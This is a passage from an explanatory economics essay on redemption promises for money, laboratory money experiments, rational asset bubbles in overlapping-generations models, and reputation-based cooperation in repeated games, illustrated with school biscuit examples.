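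In 2011 John Cochrane disputed this, doubting that offering "one kernel of corn for a billion dollars" could prevent a collapse in the value of money. He described an outcome in which everyone redeems their money with the government and the economy then does without money. Obstfeld and Rogoff reply that the promise would still hold the next day, so money could not be worthless then. In the school, a first-year would outbid the school for the stickers, because a biscuit next year, when she will have only one, is worth three times as much to her as a biscuit now, when she has three. So she would pay up to 0.6 biscuits per 100 for her first few stickers, even if all she could do with them later was hand them in for 0.2.

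Obstfeld and Rogoff argue that Cochrane's outcome requires the additional assumption that money is useful to a person only if other people use it. They accept that, under this assumption, a redemption promise might not prevent a return to barter. But they consider such a return unlikely, because the custom of using cash would not disappear overnight and people in countries with very high inflation have switched to foreign money rather than barter.

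Their reply is convincing for money that people use to save, but less so for the search models, where the usefulness of money depends on whether other people accept it. Suppose a pupil is offered a sticker for making a sweet, and expects nobody else to accept stickers. The sticker is then worth only what the school will give for it. If that is less than the trouble of making the sweet, the pupil will refuse, and so will everyone else. A government could solve this problem by setting a larger redemption value, but it would need the resources to pay it.

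Taxes can also support money. People who owe taxes need whatever the government will accept, whatever others think of it. In 1947 Abba Lerner argued that a government could secure the value of its money by requiring people to pay taxes with it. More recently, Christopher Sims found that an overlapping-generations economy has only one monetary equilibrium if the government uses taxes to buy back some money each period.

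All of these policies count as fundamentals, but they do not necessarily satisfy the no-bubble rule. With the school's promise in place, 100 stickers are worth a whole biscuit, but the right to redeem them is worth only a fifth of one, so the other four fifths are still a bubble. The no-bubble rule would therefore exclude the only equilibrium, as it did with the dividend-paying asset in Hirano and Toda's earlier example. The other versions of the rule would accept this equilibrium if holding stickers counts as payoff-relevant.

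The school could satisfy even the no-bubble rule without stickers, by taking a biscuit from each first-year and giving one to each second-year. Everyone would then eat two biscuits a year. Pensions funded by current workers' taxes work this way. But the school would have to collect a whole biscuit from every first-year, every year. To make its promise to redeem stickers believable, it only needs to be able to supply a fifth of a biscuit for each holder of 100 stickers, and in equilibrium it never has to do so.

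Redemption has other limits. Cochrane questions whether a government would keep a promise to buy money at a low price but not to sell it at that price. Obstfeld and Rogoff answer that it would lose little by keeping the promise, and that many theories of economic policy, including Cochrane's, rely on governments keeping their commitments. They concede that their proposal rules out only paths on which money becomes worthless. Some models have many paths that lead to the same stable value of money, and a floor under that value does not help choose among them.

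Purely self-fulfilling hyperinflations seem to be very rare, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice. Obstfeld and Rogoff observe that actual hyperinflations have occurred after governments printed large amounts of money to cover their deficits.

### Money in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people reach the good outcome without a government's help. In *Gift Exchange versus Monetary Exchange*, Duffy and Puzzello (2013) gave students worthless tokens in a setting where, in theory, the students could do even better without them.

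The students, in groups of 6 or 14, met in random pairs, and a virtual coin toss decided which of the two could produce and which could consume. The consumer proposed a quantity and a payment of zero or more tokens, and the producer accepted or refused. Producing $q$ units cost the producer $q$ points and gave the consumer $7\ln(1+q)$ points. After each round of meetings, the students could trade tokens for another good in a market. The game then continued with probability 5/6.

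The best quantity is 6 units, which gives a pair 7.62 points between them. With tokens, the equilibrium quantity is only 4 units, because a producer has to wait to spend the tokens and the game might end first. That gives 7.27 points, or about 95 per cent of the maximum. The students could have reached the maximum by producing 6 units for free whenever someone asked, on the understanding that anyone who was refused would stop producing from then on. Duffy and Puzzello calculated that this was an equilibrium in groups of both sizes.

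The students did not do this. More than 95 per cent of the offers that producers accepted included tokens, and quantities and prices were close to those in the monetary equilibrium. But producers accepted only 51 per cent of offers in groups of 6 and 41 per cent in groups of 14, so the students traded much less than the theory predicts. In another version, without tokens, they gave each other only small gifts and were significantly worse off. The best equilibrium was still possible without tokens, but the monetary equilibrium, which the students had been able to find, was not.

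Duffy and Puzzello contrast this with an experiment by Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari, in which groups of four could trade worthless tickets for help. Duffy and Puzzello report that the tickets did not raise the overall rate of cooperation, and suggest that norms of mutual help may be easier to sustain in such small groups. Jiang and colleagues instead count Camera and Casari's results among the evidence that people produce more when money is available.

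Jiang and colleagues' own experiment tests more directly whether people use money because they rationally expect to spend it. Three players have two meetings. In the first, player 2 can produce something for player 1, and in the second, player 3 can produce something for player 2. A player loses 1 point by producing and gains 3 by consuming. In the versions with money, player 1 starts with a worthless token.

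If players know which meeting they are in, player 3 should refuse the token because there is nobody left to give it to, and player 2 should therefore refuse it too. But if a producer cannot tell the meetings apart and expects others to accept the token, they have an even chance of being able to spend it, so accepting it gives an expected payoff of $\tfrac12\times3-1=0.5$. Producing for the token is therefore an equilibrium, and so is refusing it. The person who ends up with the token loses a point, but before anyone knows their role, everyone expects to gain.

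Each session lasted 15 rounds, with new groups each time. In some sessions, the experimenters suggested producing only for a token, or simply producing if there were no tokens. The table shows the percentage of meetings in which the producer produced.

| | No suggestion | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Token, producers unsure which meeting they are in | 52% | 62% |
| No token, producers unsure which meeting they are in | 28% | 39% |
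| Token, producers know which meeting they are in | 35% | 30% |

People produced most in the first row, the only one where production is an equilibrium. When producers knew which meeting they were in, they often accepted the token at first but gradually learned not to. In the sessions with a suggestion, production fell from 43 per cent in the first five rounds to less than a quarter in the last five. An earlier experiment had found that people traded for tokens even when no monetary equilibrium existed. Jiang and colleagues got the same puzzling result when they copied its design, which made it easier for players to treat the rounds as one long game.

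The suggestion had a statistically significant effect only when following it was an equilibrium, and only after the first five rounds. This matches Duffy and Feltovich's finding that players soon stopped following recommendations with payoffs too high for an equilibrium. However, there were only four sessions of each kind. Even with a token and a suggestion, more than a third of meetings ended without production.

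The experiment also contains an exception to Kocherlakota's argument. If everyone could see everything that had happened, player 3 would know it was the last meeting and would refuse, and so would player 2. Perfect memory would therefore leave the players with nothing, while the token lets them trade because it shows that a meeting might be the first without proving that it is.

Giving money a direct payoff may do harm, even though it seems to make the good outcome more fundamental. In *Introducing New Forms of Digital Money*, Camera (2020) compared plain tokens with tokens that yielded small payoffs. In the laboratory, the tokens with payoffs prevented a stable monetary system from emerging and lowered welfare, whether they replaced the plain tokens or circulated alongside them, although in theory they should have been an improvement. This result does not show that Obstfeld and Rogoff's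 redemption promise would fail, because that promise pays nothing to people who keep or spend their money.

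## Asset bubbles that raise or lower welfare

A bubble in land, shares or gold can change who gets what an economy produces. It can also change how much the economy produces, because people who buy into the bubble have less left to invest productively. Whether this makes them worse off depends on what the productive investment would have earned.

### When people save too much

In *Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations*, Tirole (1985) studied an economy where people work when young, live off their savings when old, and can save by investing in capital. In a small version of his model, the only good is grain, which people can eat or sow, and the number of workers is constant. If people sow $k$ sacks per worker, the next harvest is $4k^{1/4}$ sacks per worker. Workers earn three quarters of the harvest as wages, and the old people who provided the seed get the rest. Workers eat half their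 wages and save the other half.

If sowing is the only way to save, people end up sowing 1.72 sacks per worker, at which point an extra sack of seed adds only 0.67 sacks to the harvest. Everyone would be better off if everyone sowed less, but a worker who sowed less while others did not would only have less to eat in old age.

Now suppose the old own some useless seashells that everyone expects to be able to resell. Workers will hold both shells and seed only if both give the same return. Shells with a constant value return one sack for every sack spent on them, so an extra sack of seed must also return one sack. This happens when each worker sows one sack and puts the remaining half sack of savings into shells.

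| Sacks per worker | Without shells | With shells |
|---|---|---|
| Sown | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| Harvested | 4.58 | 4.00 |
| Eaten when young | 1.72 | 1.50 |
| Eaten when old | 1.14 | 1.50 |

The harvest is smaller, but people eat 3 sacks in total instead of 2.86, because they no longer sow grain that adds less to the harvest than the amount sown. If they have logarithmic utility, the gain is worth as much to them as 7 per cent more food throughout their lives.

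Nobody loses during the change either. When the shells first gain value, their owners sell them for 0.57 sacks and eat 1.72 sacks instead of 1.14. The workers who buy them eat as much as before while young, and eat 1.55 sacks instead of 1.14 when old. Later workers earn lower wages because there is less seed, but they gain more from the better return on their savings than they lose in wages.

Tirole's general condition compares the return on capital in the economy without a bubble, $\bar r$, with the population growth rate, $n$. New workers need capital too, so keeping capital per worker constant requires investing $n$ units each period for every existing unit, which earns $\bar r$. If $\bar r < n$, this investment exceeds what the capital earns, and people could consume more in every period by holding less capital.

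The same comparison determines whether a bubble can last. A bubble pays no dividends, so its value has to grow at the rate of interest to match the return on capital. If $\bar r > n$, it would eventually outgrow the savings of the people who had to buy it, and the only equilibrium has no bubble. If $\bar r$ is between zero and $n$, the bubble has a largest possible starting value. A bubble that starts there keeps pace with the economy, and the interest rate approaches $n$. One that starts smaller gradually becomes negligible. In the grain economy, shells that started at 0.60 sacks instead of 0.57 would cost 1.88 sacks seven generations later, when workers would be saving only 1.20.

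Tirole proves that the equilibrium with a lasting bubble is efficient and that the equilibria in which the bubble fades or never starts are inefficient. A rule that excludes bubbles would therefore discard the efficient equilibrium and keep an inefficient one. Keeping only locally unique equilibria would do the opposite in the grain economy, since Hirano and Toda show that with production and preferences like these, the steady state without a bubble is indeterminate whenever a steady state with a bubble exists.

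Only the total size of the bubble matters for welfare here. Tirole describes an economy where a sunspot moves part of the bubble from shares to gold or back again. Both prices can swing widely, but people who hold some of each consume the same amount either way. Banning sunspots would steady these prices without affecting anyone's welfare, whereas a ban on bubbles would bring back the excess capital.

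### Whether economies hold too much capital

In 1989 Andrew Abel and colleagues tested for excess capital by comparing investment with the income capital produces. In the grain economy without shells, people sow 1.72 sacks and get back 1.14, so they put more into capital than they take out. Martin and Ventura (2011) report in *Economic Growth with Bubbles* that Abel and colleagues found the reverse in every developed economy they examined. On average, capital in these countries earned more than the growth rate, so Tirole's argument for bubbles does not seem to apply to them.

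The test has limits because Tirole's $\bar r$ is the return that capital would earn without a bubble, and a bubble raises the return that economists can observe. Once shells have value, people sow one sack and get one back, so the bubble has removed the excess capital from the data. Martin and Ventura add that an average can hide some investments with very poor returns, which may be enough to support a bubble.

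Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Bubbly Liquidity*, argue that whether bubbles are possible depends on the return outside investors can get, such as the interest rate on safe bonds. Firms often cannot credibly promise investors everything a project will earn, so safe interest rates can be below the growth rate even when investment earns far more than the growth rate. Bubbles are then possible without excess capital, but any benefit must come from something other than reducing it.

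### Bubbles that help firms invest

Suppose a sack of grain yields 1.5 sacks if Ann sows it and 0.8 if Ben does. Ben would like to lend to Ann but cannot make her repay. If Ann owns something useless that people expect to resell, she can sell it to Ben for 0.2 sacks and sow the proceeds. The harvest rises by $0.2\times(1.5-0.8)=0.14$ sacks, and Ben also gains if he later resells it for more than the 0.16 sacks he would have grown from that grain.

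This is the mechanism in Martin and Ventura's model, and it depends on who sells the bubble. If an old person sold it to Ben, they would consume the proceeds, and investment would fall. Bubbles raise total investment only if enough of the new ones belong to productive young investors. In practice, a new bubble would be a rise in the price of shares or land that investors already own and can sell or borrow against. Martin and Ventura cite evidence that the average American company invests an extra 6 cents when its property rises in value by a dollar. This supports the link between asset prices and investment, but the link would also hold if the rise in prices had nothing to do with a bubble.

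In Farhi and Tirole's model, firms have cash before they have anything to invest it in. A higher interest rate helps them because their savings grow more in the meantime (the liquidity effect). It also hurts them, because investors will lend them less against a given future payment (the leverage effect). Suppose each firm starts with 1 unit of cash and can promise investors 0.4 units from every unit it later invests. If $R$ is what a unit of savings becomes by the next period, the firm can invest

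$$\frac{R}{1-0.4/R}.$$

Suppose other people supply assets that pay 0.16 units per firm next period. Without a bubble, $R$ is 0.8 and each firm invests 1.60. A lasting bubble worth 0.17 raises $R$ to 1 and investment to 1.67. But it also lowers the price these suppliers get for their assets from 0.20 to 0.16. Firms gain about 4 per cent and the suppliers lose 20 per cent, so the bubble is not a Pareto improvement. Farhi and Tirole observe that bubbles in their model are typically not Pareto improvements.

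Expectations can also raise a firm's own borrowing limit. In *Asset Bubbles and Credit Constraints* (Miao and Wang 2018), lenders will lend a firm more if its shares are worth more. If investors expect a high share price, the firm can borrow and invest more, and so pay higher dividends, which justify the price. If investors expect a low price, the price will be low. Miao and Wang call the difference between the two prices a bubble.

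Hirano and Toda (2024), in *Rational Bubbles*, prove that the high share price is not a bubble under the usual definition, because it equals the discounted value of the higher dividends. Miao and Wang (2025), in *Responses to "Toward Bubble Clarity"*, accept this but consider the dispute to be about words, since the extra value is still self-fulfilling. In their rejoinder, *Cry Wine and Sell Vinegar*, Hirano and Toda object that Miao and Wang had presented their work as a theory of rational bubbles.

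Which equilibria a no-bubble rule excludes depends on the definition of a bubble. The rule allows both the high price and the low one under Hirano and Toda's definition, but only the low price, with less investment, under Miao and Wang's. Requiring local uniqueness selects the high price, because Miao and Wang find other equilibrium paths arbitrarily close to the low-price steady state.

*Bubbles and Credit Constraints* (Miao and Wang, 2011), an earlier draft, describes a credit policy that removes the bubble and achieves the efficient allocation, so a government may not need the high share price at all.

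### Slower growth and crashes

A bubble that absorbs savings does lasting harm if investment benefits people other than the investor. Grossman and Yanagawa (1993), in *Asset Bubbles and Endogenous Growth*, study an economy that grows because workers become more productive over time. A bubble can exist there if the economy would otherwise grow faster than the interest rate, but it slows growth and makes every generation born after it appears worse off. Martin and Ventura report that bubbles also slow growth in Gilles Saint-Paul's 1992 model, where investment also benefits others.

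A change to the grain economy shows why. Suppose farmers learn from one another, so that every sack sown adds four sacks to the harvest, however many people sow. The person who provides the seed still gets only one sack back, and workers get the other three as wages. Workers save half their wages, or 1.5 sacks for every sack sown in the previous generation, so without shells the economy grows by 50 per cent per generation.

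Savers earn no interest, so shells can have a lasting value here too. They absorb a third of all savings, and growth stops. The old people who first sell the shells gain, and the workers who first buy them are as well off as before. But the next generation is poorer by a third than it would have been, and the one after that by more than half. A no-bubble rule would protect these later generations. So an interest rate below the growth rate is not enough to show that a bubble would help.

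Everyone gains from a beneficial bubble that is certain to last, but if it bursts, those holding it can end up worse off than if it had never existed. If people in the original grain economy unexpectedly stopped accepting shells, the old would have only the sack that their seed brought in. They would have eaten 1.5 sacks when young and 1 when old, less in both periods than if the shells had never had any value.

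The losses are larger when people have borrowed against the bubble. *A Model of Leveraged Bubbles* (Biljanovska, Galí and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of recessions that followed booms in asset prices, based on 140 years of data from many countries. Output fell more than twice as much if credit had also grown quickly during the boom. In the paper's own model, people use a useless asset as collateral for foreign loans, and there is a fixed chance each period that it becomes worthless.

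| Cause of the downturn in the model | Average fall in output from its peak |
|---|---|
| Bubble bursts | about 4% |
| Productivity falls | 6.1% |
| Both | 11.7% |

The combined fall is larger than the sum of the other two because it forces people to repay debt just as their incomes are falling. Biljanovska and colleagues find that the best tax on borrowing nearly eliminates booms of this kind and produces a gain worth about 0.3 per cent of consumption. The tax helps because individual borrowers ignore how their borrowing affects the bubble's growth, and therefore everyone's future credit. That gain comes from taxing borrowing, not from getting rid of the bubble, since the bubble also helps people to borrow when credit is tight. Miao, Wang and Zhou, in *Asset Bubbles, Collateral, and Policy Analysis*, likewise find that a land bubble can relax limits on credit but can also cause inefficiency.

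### Economies where every equilibrium has a bubble

In all these examples, a no-bubble rule leaves at least one equilibrium to choose. Hirano and Toda's necessity theorem, which the first section introduced, describes economies where it leaves none. The condition is

$$R < G_d < G,$$

where $G$ and $G_d$ are the long-run growth factors of the economy and of the asset's dividends (1.02 for growth of 2 per cent), and $R$ is the return people would earn without the asset. $R$ is low when people have a strong reason to save, for example because they earn much more when young than when old. $G_d$ is below $G$ when the asset belongs to a part of the economy that is falling behind.

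Land is one of Hirano and Toda's examples. Suppose people can work in services, which need only labour, or on farms, which also need land. Productivity doubles each generation in services but rises by only half on farms. People move out of farming, so rents rise by just 12.5 per cent per generation if wages make up half of farm income. But wages double, and workers put half of them into land because they have no other way to save, so the price of land doubles too. In the only equilibrium, discounted rents account for just 45 per cent or so of the initial price.

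Hirano and Toda argue that the condition is realistic for land, noting that the share of American workers in agriculture has fallen from about 80 per cent to below 5 per cent over two centuries. A similar result holds for the stock market if capital grows faster than labour and firms cannot easily substitute one for the other. Shareholders' income then falls further and further behind the wages that people use to buy shares.

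Tirole claimed in 1985 that a growing economy must have a bubble if it has assets that pay a constant total dividend and capital would otherwise earn a negative return. Pham and Toda (2025), in *Comment on 'Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations'*, show that this claim is wrong as stated. If an economy starts with very little capital, savers may spend so much on the dividend-paying asset that they invest too little to replace the capital. Wages fall, the next generation invests even less, and capital shrinks towards zero. The only equilibrium then has no bubble. Pham and Toda compare this to Spain in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when silver from the Americas paid for imports and domestic manufacturing declined. They also show that Tirole's conclusion holds if the economy starts with enough capital and dividends are small enough. Hirano and Toda's theorem for economies with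 capital covers only equilibria in which capital does not shrink towards zero.

Tirole also pointed out that there can be no bubble if dividends grow as fast as the economy and people can already trade the rights to all of them, because an interest rate below the growth rate would then make those rights infinitely valuable. But he argued that a bubble is still possible today because many future sources of income, such as the paintings of an artist who has not been born, cannot be sold yet.

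It is hard to tell whether any real economy meets Hirano and Toda's condition. Nobody can observe $R$, because it is the return in a hypothetical economy without trade in the asset. $G$ and $G_d$ describe growth in the infinite future, so even a century in which rents lagged behind wages would not show that they always will. But this uncertainty does not support the no-bubble rule, because anyone who applied the rule to a model that met the condition would have to give up one or the other.

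### Reserve requirements and public debt

Where a lasting bubble is the better outcome, a small change in policy can select it. Tirole considers a law that makes people hold at least a small fraction of their savings in a specified useless asset. In the grain economy, the law might require workers to put at least 1 per cent of their savings into shells. Like the school's promise to redeem stickers, this would keep the shells' value from falling below a minimum. If shells stayed at 1 per cent of savings, they would return one sack for every sack spent on them, while seed would return only about two thirds of a sack. Workers would therefore want more shells and bid up the price until shells made up a third of savings, as in the good equilibrium. Tirole shows that with a small enough requirement, the economy stays close to the efficient path throughout. A requirement of more than a third would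 do harm, because people would have to hold shells that earned less than seed.

Public debt can replace the shells. A government could sell bonds worth 0.57 sacks per worker, give the proceeds to the old, and repay each issue of bonds by selling the next. Workers would sow and eat as much as they did with the shells. No single bond would be a bubble, since each would sell for the discounted value of its repayment. But the debt as a whole would be a bubble, because the government would never use taxes to repay it. A no-bubble rule applied only to individual assets would therefore allow the better outcome, while one applied to the government's total debt would exclude it.

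Government debt has some advantages over a bubble that arises by chance. The government can choose how much debt to issue, and if people refuse to buy new bonds, it can tax them to repay the old ones. It needs these taxes if the interest rate on its debt stays above the growth rate, because the debt would otherwise outgrow the economy. But the interest rate on government debt can be below the growth rate even when the return on capital is above it, so the findings of Abel and colleagues do not settle whether a government could roll over its debt indefinitely.

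Government debt can also have the same effects as a bubble in credit markets. Farhi and Tirole describe a 2005 model by Saint-Paul in which entrepreneurs buy government bonds and use them as collateral. The bonds discourage investment in capital but make lending cheaper, and over some range they raise growth. In the example with firms that save before they invest, government debt of 0.17 units per firm would raise investment just as the bubble did, and sellers of other assets would lose just as much. In the economy where farmers learn from one another, debt that replaced the shells would stop growth as the shells did.

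## Trust that rests on memory of past conduct

Ann and Ben can also gain from trade without a sticker, a bubble or a contract, because they will meet again. Suppose each brings one biscuit to school every day and values it at 1, but values the other's biscuit at 2. At break they swap closed boxes, and each secretly decides whether to give the biscuit or keep it. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

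| | Ben gives | Ben keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gives | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other child does, each child gets 1 more by keeping the biscuit than by giving it. If they could swap only once, both would keep their biscuits and get 1, although both would get 2 if they both gave.

Giving the children a chance to swap every day makes no difference if we allow only Markov equilibria. Yesterday's boxes don't affect today's biscuits or appetites, so neither child may respond to them. A child who keeps a biscuit today therefore loses nothing tomorrow, and both children keep their biscuits every day.

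Now suppose they may respond to the past. Each gives until somebody keeps, and from then on both keep for ever. Let $\delta$ be the weight they put on the next round, which combines their patience with the chance that there will be a next round. A child who always gives gets 2 a round, while a child who keeps gets 3 today and 1 in every later round. Giving is therefore best if

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 3+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

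Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ gives $2 \ge 3-2\delta$, so $\delta$ must be at least one half. The children would carry out the threat, because once Ann expects Ben to keep his biscuits, she does best to keep hers.

This trust can work only if they don't know which swap will be the last. If they did, both would keep their biscuits that day, so neither would have anything to lose by keeping theirs the day before, and so on back to the first swap.

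### The same threats can support bad outcomes

Threats can support many outcomes besides daily swaps. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem, and Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, gives a standard version. It covers any average payoffs that the players could jointly produce and that give each player more than the minimum the others could hold them to. If all players see each other's actions, sufficiently patient players have an equilibrium with those payoffs, apart from some special cases.

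With the boxes, a child who always keeps gets at least 1, so no equilibrium gives either child less than that. The Markov restriction therefore selects the worst equilibrium for both of them. In other games, it can exclude equilibria that are worse for both. Suppose each child can also hide the other's lunch, at a cost of 1 to the hider and 3 to the victim. In the Markov equilibrium nobody hides anything, and both still get 1. In another equilibrium, both keep their biscuits and hide each other's lunch every second day, for an average of −1. A child who skips a day of hiding has their own lunch hidden every day from then on, and a child who fails to carry out this punishment takes the other's place. This equilibrium requires a $\delta$ of only one third, which is less than trust requires.

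Outsiders can lose as well. Two shops that keep prices high because each fears a price war are cooperating in the same way as Ann and Ben, but their customers pay more as a result. Anyone who argues for allowing history-dependent equilibria because some are good has to account for these cases too.

Another objection is that people might not carry out their threats. If Ann cheats and the punishment is permanent, she and Ben each get 1 a day for life, though both would prefer to go back to 2. If Ann expects Ben to agree to go back, she has no reason to be honest. A milder punishment avoids this objection. The day after cheating, Ann has to give her biscuit while Ben keeps his, and then they start afresh. Ann gains 1 by cheating and loses 2 the next day, so she is honest if $\delta$ is at least one half, as before. She also accepts the punishment at that value, because refusing would gain her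 1 today and only postpone it. Ben would not want to let her off, since he gets 3 on the day she is punished.

In the laboratory, worries about renegotiation seem to have limited influence. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) describes an experiment by Embrey and colleagues in which partners chose how much effort to put into a joint project. When a medium effort level was added, the highest effort that partners could in theory sustain with punishments they would not want to renegotiate fell from high to medium. Subjects rarely chose medium effort, but they did use more forgiving punishments when the theory called for short ones.

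### When people forget

Bhaskar and colleagues' result is a more serious difficulty for some kinds of trust. It applies to a tuck shop that serves one new pupil a day, though not to the boxes, because Ann and Ben choose at the same time. The pupil decides whether to pay in advance, and the shop then decides whether to hand over the biscuit. Each pupil knows only how the shop treated the previous one.

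The shop's conduct today can influence only tomorrow's pupil, who will not know what happened yesterday. The shop therefore has no reason to base its treatment of today's pupil on what happened yesterday, so today's pupil has no reason to consider it either. But if pupils ignore the shop's record, the shop gains nothing by being honest, so no pupil pays.

If no one had small private reasons for preferring one action to another, the shop could sometimes avoid this. It might be honest just often enough to leave pupils indifferent about paying, and pupils might pay less often after it had cheated. Private reasons remove the indifference and so eliminate this equilibrium. Bhaskar and colleagues make the argument with a chain store that wants a reputation for fighting off rivals. They also apply it to gifts from young to old in Samuelson's overlapping-generations model. Such gifts can be efficient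 when people have short memories, but they do not survive small shocks to people's preferences.

How much this counts against trust in practice depends on whether people forget and whether they act simultaneously. George Mailath and Wojciech Olszewski proved in 2011 that players who move simultaneously can support almost any folk-theorem outcome with finite memories and strict incentives. Small private shocks do not disturb such equilibria.

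### A central bank's reputation

In 1983 Robert Barro and David Gordon used reputation to explain how a government might keep inflation low without any law that required it. In their model, people form expectations of inflation, $\pi^e$, before the government chooses actual inflation, $\pi$. The government dislikes inflation but likes to surprise people with it, because a surprise raises employment for a while. Suppose its cost each year is

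$$\tfrac12\pi^2-10(\pi-\pi^e),$$

with inflation in per cent. Whatever people expect, another point of inflation is worth having until inflation reaches 10 per cent. People know this and expect 10 per cent, so there is no surprise and the cost is 50. With expected and actual inflation of zero, the cost would be zero. Past inflation does not appear in the formula, so inflation is 10 per cent every year in the Markov equilibrium.

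Suppose instead that people expect 2 per cent inflation if last year's inflation matched their expectations, and 10 per cent if it did not. Keeping inflation at 2 per cent gives the government a loss of 2 each year. Raising it to 10 per cent would change this year's loss to −30, an improvement of 32, but next year's loss would be 50 instead of 2, an increase of 48. The government therefore keeps inflation at 2 per cent if its weight on next year's loss is at least $32/48$, or two thirds.

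With the same one-year punishment, the policymaker could not keep inflation at zero, because it would gain 50 now from a surprise and lose 50 a year later, which matters less to it. If people never trusted it again after a surprise, zero inflation would be an equilibrium as long as the policymaker gave each year at least half the weight of the year before, the same threshold as for Ann and Ben.

This account is weak because it doesn't explain why millions of people would settle on the same punishment. At a weight of two thirds, any inflation rate between 2 and 10 per cent is also an equilibrium under the one-year punishment. The Markov restriction would give a single prediction, but it would rule out every equilibrium better than 10 per cent inflation.

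### Trust among strangers

Ann and Ben know whom to blame, but in a larger school, pupils might swap boxes with a different person each day and never learn who it was. Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation even when each person knows only their own experience. Everyone gives until they meet someone who keeps, and from then on they keep too. A cheat's first victim cheats others, who cheat others in turn, until the cheating reaches the person who started it.

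With four pupils paired at random, distrust takes at least two rounds to come back to a pupil who cheats. The cheater may find another honest partner in the meantime, so trust requires a $\delta$ of about 0.69 instead of 0.5. In larger groups distrust takes longer to come back, but not much longer, because it spreads like a rumour.

Wolitzky argues that this makes cooperation in large groups look too easy. If each person has some small, fixed chance of being someone who always cheats, then in a large enough anonymous group, average payoffs are close to those of complete distrust in every equilibrium, however patient people are. One more cheat hardly changes how anyone else behaves, so a cheat is treated almost as well as an honest person without giving anything. The result holds even if people recognise one another, provided they seldom meet the same person again. Gossip can restore cooperation,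 because partners who tell each other what they think of everyone else pass on far more information than a single exchange reveals.

People can also stay with partners they trust, but being free to leave lowers their average payoff. Suppose each pair has a 90 per cent chance of still being at school the next day, and a pupil who cheats can immediately find a new partner who doesn't know about it. If new partners trusted each other at once, a pupil could cheat a different partner every day and get 3 each time. Trust works if new partners keep their biscuits for the first two days and start giving on the third. A new pupil's average payoff, weighted by the chance of each day arriving, is then 1.81 instead of 2.

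### How often people cooperate

Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Subjects played a prisoner's dilemma in fixed pairs, then started a new game with someone else. In the repeated games, a random draw after each round decided whether the pair continued. The table shows Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round of a game where the gain from cheating and the loss from being cheated are half as large as in Ann and Ben's. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least one third.

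| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners barely respond to the chance of meeting again, but experienced players respond strongly. Across all the experiments, 53 per cent of people cooperated in the first round of their fifteenth game when cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 17 per cent when it could not. Many of the games where it could not be an equilibrium lasted only one round.

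So the Markov prediction of permanent defection fails in these games, but so does the assumption that people will find the best equilibrium. One reason people may not find it is that Ann risks getting nothing if she gives, since Ben may never give. Suppose she thinks he will either always keep or give until somebody keeps. With their payoffs, she should give only if she thinks the probability that he gives until somebody keeps is at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$. This threshold is 1 when $\delta=\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ when $\delta=\tfrac23$, and $\tfrac19$ when $\delta=0.9$. Dal Bó and Fréchette find high rates of cooperation only when cooperating is worthwhile even for players who have considerable doubt that the other will cooperate.

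People do seem to use threats. In one small experiment with payoffs equivalent to Ann and Ben's and a 75 per cent chance of another round, an estimated 30 per cent of subjects always defected, 21 per cent cooperated until the other player defected and then never cooperated again, and 40 per cent cooperated first, then copied the other player's last move. Simple kindness doesn't explain this well, because in other experiments subjects cooperated less when they knew the round was the last, and generosity in a separate game did not predict who would cooperate when cooperation could be an equilibrium.

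The Markov restriction describes behaviour better in some more complicated games. Emanuel Vespa had subjects draw on a shared resource that grew back over time. The most common behaviour was Markov, but it became less common as the gains from full cooperation rose.

Strangers cooperate much less than fixed pairs. John Duffy and Jack Ochs used payoffs equivalent to the boxes and a 90 per cent chance of another round, but changed subjects' partners every round within groups of 6 or 14. Kandori's cooperative equilibrium existed for both group sizes, yet subjects soon cooperated about as little as people who play only once. Camera and Casari found more cooperation in groups of four, especially when everyone could see who had done what. In the second round, subjects who met a new partner cooperated 89 per cent of the time if that person had cooperated with someone else, and 62 per cent if not.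 Subjects who met the same partner again cooperated 96 per cent of the time if that partner had cooperated with them, and 40 per cent if not, so people mainly punished those who had failed to cooperate with them personally.

### Laws, contracts and public records

As in the game of chicken, a fine of slightly more than 1 would produce the good outcome without memory, and the Markov restriction would allow it. Here the fine would be for keeping a biscuit, so a teacher would have to open the boxes. Trust gains each child 1 a day, so inspection is worthwhile only if it costs less than 1 per child per day. If the teacher opened one box in ten, the fine would have to exceed 10, more than three times what a child can get from a day's swap.

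Contracts can do the same for central banks. In the inflation example, a banker who shared the government's aims but lost 10 for every point of inflation would choose zero inflation every year. Carl Walsh proposed contracts of this kind in 1995. McCallum objected that they only move the problem, because a government that likes surprise inflation would not want to enforce the penalty. The same question arises for laws in general. Wolitzky points out that judges and police officers are presumably rational too, with their own incentives. If they enforce the law because others would otherwise punish or stop obeying them, the law also depends on memory of past conduct.

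Keeping a public record often costs less than using a court. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* also contains a folk theorem for communities in which everyone carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes systematically with their conduct. A bad reputation, like the list that could replace the stickers, is payoff-irrelevant history, so a strict Markov restriction excludes responses to it. A licence is payoff-relevant if the law stops people from trading without one, so the restriction allows responses to it.

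Records also have to contain the right information. Suppose pupils who swap with strangers can look up how often a partner has kept a biscuit, but not why. They should give biscuits to honest partners and keep them from cheats. They will want to do this only if keeping a biscuit from an honest partner loses them more than 1 through worse treatment later, and keeping one from a cheat loses them less than 1. Both conditions cannot hold, because the two acts look the same in the record and so lead to the same later treatment. Wolitzky shows that also recording what the partner did in each swap solves this.

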